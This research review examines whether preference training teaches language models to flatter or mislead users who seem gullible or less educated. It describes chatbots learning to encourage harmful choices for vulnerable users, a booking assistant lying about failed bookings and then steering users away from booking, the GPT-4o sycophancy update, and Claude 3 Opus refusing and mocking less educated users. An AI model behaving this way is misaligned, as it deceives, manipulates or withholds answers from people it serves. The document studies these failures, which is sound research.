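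The result with 2% of users depends heavily on a clear signal of who is gullible. Suppose that a cue is right 95% of the time for both groups. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 19 of the 20 gullible ones, but also 49 of the 980 others. Only 28% of the flagged users would be gullible, so a chatbot that encouraged all of them would displease most of them. Rare vulnerabilities are therefore hard to exploit unless something like a stored profile identifies the vulnerable users.

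Lack of knowledge is far more common. On many subjects, novices make up half the population or more, so a less accurate cue is enough. In the knuckles example, where half the raters were novices, a cue that was right about 73% of the time reduced the reward gap to zero.

### Why standard tests missed it

The trained chatbots looked almost normal on public tests. Williams and colleagues used two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues' study and a test of toxic language. Training often made no difference to the scores, even when every user had rewarded harmful replies. The therapist chatbot trained with 2% gullible users scored no differently from the starting model. A general test is unlikely to catch behaviour that appears only with a certain kind of user, unless its prompts happen to describe such a user.

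The researchers also let some trained models write out their reasoning before they answered. This reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, which would make the problem harder to spot for anyone relying on the model's explanation.

The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. They first added ordinary safety data to each round, from either HH-RLHF or a similar dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the training data, the therapist's harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But its scores on the public tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

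The other remedy was to filter the conversations with GPT-4o-mini, which vetoed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried a general instruction, a longer list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly the best.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead. This happened even though the filter had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions described hiding errors as deceptive. Training can still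 reward any behaviour that the filter's judge fails to detect.

### What the difference between the experiments means

When the prompt says nothing about the rater, a model can learn only errors that raters in general reward. For example, Wen and colleagues' programming model would have given the same tangled code to an expert or a beginner. Because everyone receives the same flawed answer, a developer who has better raters check a sample of answers has a fair chance of finding the problem. When the prompt does describe the rater, the model can learn to give bad answers only to the people who reward them, so the developer's sample would need to include prompts from those people.

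Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit individually than users, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answers. Their main exception is annotators who chat with the model and then judge its answers, as in the work behind HH-RLHF, since what they write can reveal something about them.

The experiment skipped one step of the hypothesis, however, because the simulated user rated each reply directly and no reward model had to learn that some users rate differently from others. A learned reward model might miss a pattern that appears in only 2% of its data, or it might fail to distinguish the two groups. The results are good evidence that a policy will use such a difference once the reward contains it, but much weaker evidence of how often a reward model would learn it from real votes.

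### Gullible is not the same as uninformed

The gullible users in the therapy setting approved of harmful replies because they wanted encouragement, not because they lacked a fact. A smoker who wants permission to keep smoking usually knows that smoking is harmful, whereas someone who believes the myth about knuckles may have no stake in it and may be glad to learn the truth. In the worked example, novices preferred the myth only 65% of the time, so their feedback gives a weaker and noisier training signal than feedback from a simulated user who reliably rewards encouragement.

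The booking setting comes closer to testing a lack of knowledge, because users rewarded the lie only because they could not see that the tool had failed. But no user could see the failure, so the assistant could not target the less informed ones. Williams and colleagues tested targeting only where users differed in gullibility, not in knowledge. A more direct test would let some users see the failed booking, hide it from the others, and show in the prompt which kind of user was asking. If the assistant learned to lie only to users who could not see the failure, that would be a clear case of user-dependent sandbagging.

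Later work also suggests that models treat ignorance differently from other weaknesses. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and a sales goal that the customer could not see. An airline's assistant, for example, might have to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. Each customer mentioned one fact about themselves, such as being short of money, and a matched customer said the opposite. The researchers measured how much more often replies used that fact to push the company's option once the assistant had its goal, and compared this increase between the two customers.

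Across the nine open models, a direct instruction to pursue the goal raised this kind of pressure by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money trouble than for those without, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. The increase was 3.4 points smaller for customers who said they did not understand how such things work than for those who said they did. The study used prompts to produce this behaviour, so it doesn't show what preference training would teach. It also counted only replies that used the customer's statement as an argument, so it would have missed an assistant that gave uninformed customers worse information without mentioning their lack of knowledge.

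Real people may also be harder to sort into types than simulated ones. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance with manipulative output varied with its framing, such as appeals to authority or urgency, even when the underlying task was comparable. It concludes that vulnerability is not necessarily a fixed characteristic of the user. Training has a more consistent target when a simulated user always rewards the same kind of reply than when a real person is credulous one day and sceptical the next.

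User feedback can change the facts a model asserts as well as its tone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user trying to mislead a model could, by voting on its answers, make it state falsehoods to other people. A novice who likes a familiar answer has no such intent, but the result still means we can't assume that preference training affects only a model's style and not its knowledge.

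### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a deployed product is the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations in 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among the signals the company uses to shape its models, but did not say what had changed. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, explained that the update had added a reward signal based on those votes, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement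 on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update is a real case in which feedback from the users who wrote the prompts contributed to more agreeable answers. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, made several changes at once, and published no comparison with a version trained without that feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

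OpenAI did not report in either explanation whether the update treated some users worse than others. Its closest remark was that it had seen cases where the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. The episode therefore supports the claim that votes from users can reward agreement, but does not show whether the model learned to agree with some users more than others.

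The checks before the release failed in much the same way as the public tests in Williams and colleagues' study. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the users' reactions were positive. Those reactions were not an independent check, because the update had partly trained the model to win users' approval.

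OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy before each release, and let volunteers try some new versions early, but it did not promise to stop using votes. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the comparison tests with users looked good.

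## Whether models answer less accurately for users who seem less educated

Several studies have tested whether finished chat models treat some users worse than others. In most of them, researchers put a short biography of the user before a question with a known answer, vary the biography, and count how often the model is right.

### The first test

Perez and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. As later papers describe it, they generated profiles of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users and put these profiles before questions from *TruthfulQA* (2021). According to Park and colleagues, accuracy dropped for the "uneducated" users.

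TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories. It suits the hypothesis because many of the tempting wrong answers are popular misconceptions. The best model in the original study, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

However, Perez and colleagues' result is hard to interpret. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that the earlier team used a single set of questions, did not test publicly available models, and did not report accuracy without a biography. Without that baseline, a gap could mean the model did worse than usual for uneducated users or better than usual for educated ones.

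### Three models from 2024

Poole-Dayan and colleagues added the baseline and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on all of TruthfulQA and 1,000 questions from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. Every question was multiple choice, and a system prompt told the model to reply with one of the options. The researchers ran each experiment four times.

The first set of biographies, mostly written by GPT-4, described people with higher or lower levels of education who were either native English speakers or spoke poor English. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated people than with no biography. On SciQ, Claude was less accurate for both less educated people. Llama was clearly less accurate only for the one who spoke poor English, and GPT-4 was not less accurate for either. Accuracy dropped most when the user had little education and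 also spoke poor English.

To isolate the effect of education, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies that differed in education level but had very similar language and identical hobbies and other details. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and test | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
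|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |

Only Claude did worse for the less educated person in every pair. Its accuracy differed by about 2.4 points for the Americans, but by 11 points (TruthfulQA) and 25 points (SciQ) for the Iranians. GPT-4's differences were all below one point and went in both directions. Llama did worse on the science questions with any of these biographies than with none, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one.

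In another experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted real biographies of PhD students by changing the names and countries. Llama answered 89% to 91% of the science questions correctly with these biographies, whereas the generated biographies of educated people had lowered its accuracy to 67% and 77%. The researchers report no systematic difference between real and generated biographies, but for Llama the choice of biography mattered more than the education it described.

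GPT-4 answered about 96% of the science questions correctly for the PhD students and 93% to 94% for a matching set of less educated people from the United States, Iran and China. This difference is hard to interpret because the less educated people's biographies were GPT-4's adaptations, so the two sets differed in who wrote them as well as in education.

TruthfulQA labels 437 of its questions adversarial because they target weaknesses in models' truthfulness. With the first set of biographies, GPT-4 and Llama were significantly less accurate for less educated users on these questions but not on the rest, which fits the hypothesis well. Claude did not show this pattern. Its accuracy fell most on SciQ, where most of the wrong options are not popular myths.

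### Wrong answers, refusals and condescension

Refusals partly explain Claude's results, because this study measures accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal lowers it as much as a wrong answer. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 refused 0.03% of questions from the same users, and Llama refused 1.83%.

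The published figures roughly separate refusals from wrong answers. For less educated Americans, Claude refused only 3.0% of questions, slightly fewer than with no biography, yet its accuracy fell by almost 4 points on each test, so that drop must come from wrong answers. For the five less educated foreigners with tabulated results, accuracy fell by about 11 points on average while refusals rose by about 7, so refusals could account for up to about two thirds of this larger drop.

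The hypothesis about raters explains wrong answers better than refusals. If raters reward a familiar myth, the model should state the myth rather than decline to answer. The 2024 version of the paper quotes a refusal in which Claude called the terminology too technical for someone from a small village and added, "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you." Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training may have taught the model to withhold information to avoid misinforming people. Claude also refused to answer questions about nuclear power, weapons, drugs and anatomy from less educated users from Iran or Russia, which looks more like misplaced caution about safety.

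The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for educated users and for the other models. Some replies were in mock dialect, such as "I tink da monkey gonna learn". One contained a stage direction about speaking in broken English, which suggests that Claude was continuing the biography in the user's voice instead of answering the user. Claude could imitate users this way even if no rater had ever approved a false answer.

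Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that biases in the training text and raters who reward answers matching what they already believe may both contribute to the lower accuracy. Their experiment cannot separate these causes because they tested only finished models. They also acknowledge that language models tend to caricature the people they describe, so the generated biographies may exaggerate the effect.

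### No difference on reasoning questions

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff found no drop in accuracy for users who seemed less educated. In June 2024 they tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, on 750 reasoning questions preceded by "very educated" or "very uneducated" biographies. The questions covered subjects such as common sense, arithmetic and school science. They picked 150 by hand from each of five tests because they had found many faulty questions in tests of this kind.

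Average accuracy fell by about 1 point with either biography, and neither change was statistically significant. The models did 0.1 points better for the "uneducated" users than for the "educated" ones.

Vaugrante and colleagues call this a conceptual replication, meaning that they tested the same idea with different questions and models. The change of questions matters a great deal because novices have no widespread false belief about the answer to most arithmetic problems, so raters' ignorance would not consistently favour one wrong answer over the right one. The main exception is the cognitive reflection test, which made up a fifth of the questions. A classic example asks for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Even here, people make the mistake while answering the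 question rather than because of a false belief they already held.

The models could also reason before answering, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues told models to reply with one of the options. Working through a problem might reduce the influence of the user's biography.

The average over six models could hide an effect in one of them. If one model became 4 points less accurate, as Claude did for less educated Americans, the average would fall by only about 0.7 points. The reported statistics are consistent with an average drop of up to about 3 points.

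The absence of misconceptions doesn't fully explain why Vaugrante and colleagues found no drop in accuracy, because Claude 3 Opus did worse for less educated users on SciQ, which also consists mostly of questions without a popular myth. Their 150 school science questions may have been too few to reveal a similar drop. A fall of 4 percentage points would mean six more mistakes, which could easily happen by chance. Their result is therefore good evidence against a large, general loss of accuracy for less educated users, but it provides little evidence about questions on which novices hold a tempting false belief.

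### When the expert gets less

Newer models sometimes give self-described experts less information than novices. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in April and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3. Twelve invented users, from a 16-year-old student to a retired pharmacist, asked four questions about quitting smoking. A program checked each reply for seven kinds of basic information, such as nicotine replacement, prescription medicines and withdrawal symptoms.

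Five of the six models gave experts fewer of these facts than they gave novices. Claude Sonnet gave novices 4.17 facts on average and experts 2.74, and Claude Haiku gave novices 4.42 and experts 3.44. The differences for the Gemini models and Grok were between 0.34 and 0.53. But GPT-5.5 gave novices 4.72 facts and experts 4.92. In one reply to a 40-year-old lung specialist who asked how to quit smoking, Claude Sonnet included two of the seven facts and discussed the shame that health workers feel about smoking.

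Although this could be a reasonable adjustment for someone who already knows the basics, the medicines are part of the answer to the question, and Yousefi and colleagues note that a specialist may know a drug exists without ever having considered taking it. They also checked whether experts got the same facts in fewer, denser words. Claude's replies to experts were no longer than its replies to novices, and they take this as evidence against that explanation, but nobody read and scored the replies.

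Novices fared worse on another measure, as all six models were more likely to refer them to a doctor or another authority. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of replies to novices and 26% of replies to experts, and Claude Haiku in 61% and 9%. The program counted any reply containing a phrase such as "talk to your doctor", so these figures include replies that answered the question fully and then recommended a doctor.

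Expertise may not have caused either difference, because the invented users also differed in occupation and smoking history. The 40-year-old novice was an office manager who had smoked a pack a day for 15 years, while the lung specialist had smoked in secret. Age also affected the answers, with every model naming prescription medicines 32 to 67 percentage points less often to teenagers than to adults, though medical guidance partly justifies this.

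Two of the questions came close to testing a misconception, since they asked how to quit with gummies or a necklace, neither of which is an approved method. But the researchers counted only the seven kinds of information and did not record whether the models told users that these methods were unproven. Their measure therefore could not distinguish a model that corrected the idea for experts but went along with it for novices from one that corrected it for everyone.

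The researchers also tried a system prompt that listed the core facts every user should receive but let the model adapt its tone and vocabulary. This narrowed the gap between experts and novices in three of the five models that had shown it. With the prompt, the reply to the lung specialist included five of the seven facts. But Grok's replies became much shorter, and its average fell from 6.14 facts to 5.53 on questions other than the one about pregnancy.

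### Correcting students and professors

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) directly tested whether models correct false statements. The researchers made the statements by filling in wrong answers to exam questions, then included them in requests to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. The user was either a student preparing for an exam, who asked for search terms or study resources related to the statement, or a professor of the subject, who asked for academic papers about it. Neither asked whether the statement was true.

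The models pushed back in some way in 65.3% of their replies. When they did, they seemed more likely to tell the student outright that the statement was false, and to use softer or more indirect wording with the professor. This looks more like sycophancy towards a confident expert who is wrong than user-dependent sandbagging, which would produce the opposite pattern.

However, the comparison has a serious flaw. The student asked for search terms for an exam, while the professor asked for a list of academic papers, which leaves less room for a correction. Many of the false statements were ordinary wrong exam answers, not myths a novice would be likely to believe. The study shows that apparent expertise does not reliably lead to plainer corrections, but it doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

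Users may miss indirect corrections. Almost three in ten replies mixed pushback with affirmation, usually with the affirmation first. In an experiment with 300 people, the researchers found that these ambiguous replies may fail to correct a false belief. A test that marked them as correct would miss this problem.

### Cues in the writing itself

*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, on more than 12,000 prompts written by 124 native and non-native English speakers. On tasks with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. But when predicting the rating in a food review, it was right 77% of the time for native speakers and 84% for non-native speakers.

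Telling the model about the user had a much larger effect in one case. When Reusens and colleagues instructed Sonnet to respond as if to a non-native speaker, its accuracy on the objective tasks fell from 87% to 63%. But it answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, so at least some of the drop came from the change of language rather than worse knowledge. The experiment is also weak evidence about education, because most of the participants described their English as advanced.

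In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) controlled the quality of the writing more closely. They had a language model translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency, rated from 1 to 4 on spelling, vocabulary, organisation and other aspects. They then tested 34 openly available models on writing tasks such as drafting emails and summaries. A one-point improvement in one aspect of the prompt raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Replies from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

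Spelling and punctuation were among the aspects with the larger effects, but this may not support the hypothesis. Another language model scored the replies against a fluent version of the request, so a reply would score lower if a badly written prompt caused a misunderstanding, even if the model that replied had made no judgement about the user. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that some aspects of fluency may affect how clearly the prompt communicates the request. They measured the quality of the writing and did not test whether models repeated misconceptions.

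Other studies have tested whether factual answers change with the user. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real chatbot conversations and added the same questions to the end of each. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. Even though the final questions were identical, the replies of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B varied with the identity of the user in the earlier conversation, in some subjects on more than half the questions.

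Kearney and colleagues examined education among other traits, but found the strongest effects for age, religion, region, gender and ethnicity. They chose to measure whether answers were consistent across groups, not whether they were correct. For medicine and law, they also chose the questions on which each model was most uncertain, which would make its answers easier to shift. Some people may have mentioned their identity in the conversation, so the models were not necessarily responding to writing style.

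An uncertain tone can also change a model's medical advice, but not always in the same direction. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) describes cases in which researchers rewrote a patient's message to sound less sure. The majority opinion of physicians stayed the same, but a model recommended more care than the patient needed in some cases and less in others. This suggests that models are sensitive to wording, not that they consistently give worse advice to patients who sound unsure.

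### The missing test of current models

No published study appears to have tested a model released in 2026 on common misconceptions while changing only how educated the user seems. The audits of GPT-5.5 and other 2026 models measured missing facts or the wording of corrections, and both changed other things along with the user's expertise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with user profiles included newer models but did not vary education separately. The clearest evidence of lower accuracy for less educated users therefore comes from Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024.

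A better test would ask each misconception question in at least three versions, one with no cue about the user's education, one with signs of education, and one with signs of little education. It would use many biographies at each level, so that one odd description could not produce the result. Another set of prompts would replace the biographies with differences in spelling and vocabulary, once researchers had checked that readers understood the question equally well in each version. The models would answer in their own words, and people who knew the facts would separately count false statements, refusals, and failures to correct the misconception.

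Such a test would not have to be very large. Because the model answers the same questions for both users, only the questions it gets right for one user and wrong for the other affect the comparison. Suppose the model is right only for the educated user on 6% of questions and right only for the other user on 3%. Accuracy then differs by 3 percentage points, and a test with about 780 questions would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. TruthfulQA is slightly larger than that. However, a strong model may answer nearly all of TruthfulQA's questions correctly for both users, in which case researchers would need questions about less familiar misconceptions that the model still sometimes repeats.

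## Whether the behaviour comes from pretraining or from preference training

Park and colleagues suggest that models imitate a link between careless writing and worse answers in their training text. If so, sandbagging can arise without any reward. For example, if 5% of replies to carefully worded questions about cracking knuckles repeated the myth that it causes arthritis, compared with 40% of replies to misspelled ones, a perfect predictor would reproduce both rates. A larger model would copy the difference more accurately.

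Park and colleagues cite findings that models became more sycophantic with more parameters but not with more reinforcement learning, and suggest that sycophancy may be a sophisticated kind of imitation. But they do not measure how often errors follow badly written questions in real training text, and the link could be weak. For example, doctors answer misspelled questions on health forums, and a good children's encyclopedia uses simple words without getting the facts wrong.

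### What each explanation predicts

If imitation causes sandbagging, a base model, which has completed only pretraining, should already answer the misspelled question less accurately. If raters' approval causes it, the base model should answer both versions equally accurately, and the difference should appear during preference training.

Both causes could also operate together. Let *L* be the log-odds of a true answer for a user who seems educated, minus the log-odds for one who does not. Ideal preference training adds the reward gap divided by β to each user's log-odds, so

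$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + \frac{D}{\beta},$$

where *D* is the difference between the reward gaps on the two users' prompts. Imitation supplies the first term and the raters supply the second. If the reward ignores who is asking, *D* is zero and training leaves *L* exactly as it was.

Suppose the starting model gives the true answer to 80% of users who seem educated and 60% of the others. The table applies the two extreme rewards from the earlier expert and novice example, again with 1/β = 2.

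| | Seems educated | Seems less educated | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80% | 60% | 0.98 |
| After, with a reward that ignores the user | 92% | 81% | 0.98 |
| After, with a reward fitted to each group | 99.7% | 30% | 6.6 |

In the second row, the accuracy gap shrinks from 20 points to 11, although the model depends on the user as much as before. A smaller percentage-point gap therefore doesn't show that training removed what the model had imitated.

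The formula does not cover supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which comes before preference training. If those answers are equally accurate however the prompt is written, this stage should weaken any tendency the model learned from imitating pretraining text to be less accurate with users who seem less knowledgeable.

### Influence and firmness

No published study appears to report how accuracy varies with the user's apparent education at each of these stages. The most detailed measurements concern a related behaviour, in which a model drops a correct answer after somebody suggests a wrong one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five lineages of open models: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each lineage has a base model and at least one fine-tuned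 descendant, and Tülu-3 shares its base model with Llama-3.1. The OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 checkpoints also include versions saved after supervised fine-tuning and after direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The models answered multiple-choice questions from four tests, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" placed in front. Yao and colleagues read off the probability of each letter and calculated two quantities. The gap is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one, so it measures how firmly the model holds its answer. The push is the part of that lead which the suggestion removes:

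$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}.$$

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its original answer's lead. For example, a model with a lead of 2 (odds of about seven to one) may switch after a push of 3. A descendant with a lead of 6 keeps its answer after the same push, even though the suggestion influenced it just as much.

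Fine-tuning multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, while accuracy on three of the four tests changed by only a few percentage points. The fine-tuned models switched less often than their base models after a suggestion in the prompt, but mostly because they were firmer. The same firmness would make them less likely to switch from a wrong answer when a user tried to correct it.

### Base models already rank their sources

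Yao and colleagues also varied how strongly the suggestion was made and who made it: the user, a professor who specialises in the topic, a stranger, or a stranger who is almost always wrong. They chose ten comparisons, such as whether the professor sways the model more than the unreliable stranger, and checked whether each had the same direction in a base model and its released descendant. Across five pairs of models and four tests, the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases.

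That figure covers only the direction of each comparison. In the base models, the effects of the strongest and weakest suggestions differed by only one or two units of log-odds. This range was several times wider in the final versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not in the Llama-3.1 lineage. Much of the effect was also unrelated to credibility. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse any answer, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

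Base models gave the professor some extra credit, but a consistent discount for the stranger who is nearly always wrong appeared only after fine-tuning. The discount was small in most of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models but reached about 4 units in larger Qwen2.5 models. Larger base models also gave more weight to the professor relative to the user, so part of the sensitivity to expertise comes from pretraining and grows with scale.

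These results bear only partly on sandbagging. They support one premise of the imitation explanation, that pretraining alone can teach a model to answer differently depending on cues about credibility. But the experiment varied who makes a claim, not how able the user seems to check the answer. A model could trust professors over strangers and still give every user the same answer to the bare question about knuckles, which contains no claim. In the version closest to a test of sandbagging, the user admits to getting such things wrong almost every time but then suggests an answer, so it still measures how far the model follows the user.

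### Giving way in conversation

The results were different when the objection came after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues had the user reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no alternative. They divided the questions into fifths by how firmly each model held its answer. The base models dropped 20% or fewer of their answers in nearly every group, and almost none of their firmest. The released models dropped over half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. OLMo-2's base model couldn't be included because it stopped answering with a letter.

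This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu-3 it was strongest at that stage and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use raters' choices between answers, so their approval cannot have directly caused the tendency seen at that stage. It could still have an indirect influence if the example answers come from a chatbot that has been through preference training.

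Models abandoned their answers even more often when the user named an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the fine-tuned models changed their answers to 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers at every fine-tuned stage. But Qwen2.5 Instruct changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so fine-tuning does not have to make a model this compliant.

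### Whose expertise counts

Other studies seem to conflict over whether claimed expertise matters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, had users state a wrong answer to questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Seven models agreed with the users 63.7% of the time on average. The paper reports that whether users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced experts changed this rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

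Three studies from 2026 found much more deference to higher authority. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, followed by a hint from a person of one of four ranks. On one set of medical questions, a wrong hint lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model by 1.9 points when it came from a first-year medical student and by 35.6 points when it came from a board-certified physician. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found the same ordering of medical ranks in three other models.

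In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that nine others had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. On reading comprehension questions, the models followed a wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it came from experts and 16.0% when it came from other language models. Friends had about as much influence as the language models.

In all three studies the expert was someone other than the user. Joswin and colleagues give this as one of three possible reasons for the conflict. The other two are that the 2025 study's levels described skill instead of naming a recognised rank, and that the speaker's field often did not match the question.

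In the appendix to *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang and colleagues repeat the test with the same kinds of descriptions in the third person, which lets us examine the first reason separately. The table shows the change in agreement, in percentage points, from beginners to advanced experts.

| Model | User's own expertise | Third party's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | −3.5 | +10.6 |
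| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | −2.9 | +11.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −0.7 | +5.9 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 0.0 | +9.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | +7.2 | +2.1 |
| OPT 6.7B | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Falcon 7B | −3.0 | −6.4 |

In the four instruction-tuned models, a third party's expertise raised agreement by 6 to 11 points, while the user's own claim of expertise had no effect or slightly lowered it. So who holds the expertise explains a good part of the conflict, but probably not all of it, since the gap between the medical student and the physician was far larger. The table also contradicts the paper's figure of 4.4 points, showing that Pythia's agreement rose by 7.2 points when the user claimed more expertise.

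The last three models had no instruction tuning, and a third party's expertise did not consistently raise their agreement. This may mean that fine-tuning strengthens deference to experts, but these models come from different families than the other four, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The three studies from 2026 tested no base models, and, as Yao and colleagues point out, their results are consistent with the behaviour coming from either pretraining or preference training.

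*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models generally gave way more often when a user who objected to an answer claimed to be an expert in the field. The claim made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B more likely to give way overall, while in GPT-5.4 it mattered mainly when the model was uncertain. These models are larger than those in the 2025 study, and users objected at a different point in the conversation. Either difference could explain why the two studies' results conflict.

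Deference to a source and deference to a user also seem to rely on partly separate mechanisms. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The source was more persuasive in most of the eight models, though the comparison isn't perfectly matched because the user was only "pretty sure". Removing the activation direction associated with the source in Qwen3.5 reduced agreement with the source by 69.6 points and with the user by only 16.8. Removing the direction associated with the user reduced agreement with the source by 10.8 points and with the user by 41.6. Results about experts whom a user merely mentions may therefore be weak evidence of how a model treats the user.

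### Conflicting results across stages

The stage at which deference appears depends heavily on the test. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from five families on seven misleading cues, including a user's guess, an irrelevant fact and a fake earlier answer from the assistant. In four families, the base model's rate of switching from a right answer to the suggested wrong one was at most 4% of the tuned model's. In OLMo-2, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

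This is hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models switch answers more often than the models trained from them after a suggestion in the prompt. The mix of cues may explain some of the discrepancy, since the fake earlier answer resembles a conversation and OLMo-2 Instruct followed it about 99% of the time. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that when an authority's wrong claim followed the question, Llama-3.1's base model deferred to it 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 85%. Gupta and colleagues counted only 11 switches in a Llama-3.1 base model across all their cues.

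The fifth family in their study was Qwen2.5, whose base model switched about one and a half times as often as the tuned one. Qwen2.5's developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues could not test whether this caused the exception, but it is a reason to be careful with recent base models. If the pretraining text contains chatbot output, a base model may have learned behaviour that preference training first produced in another model.

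*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of sycophancy increasing during preference training. The researchers asked OLMo-3-7B questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 different objections. The model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The rate then stayed about the same during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. But in Tülu-3, DPO lowered the rate slightly.

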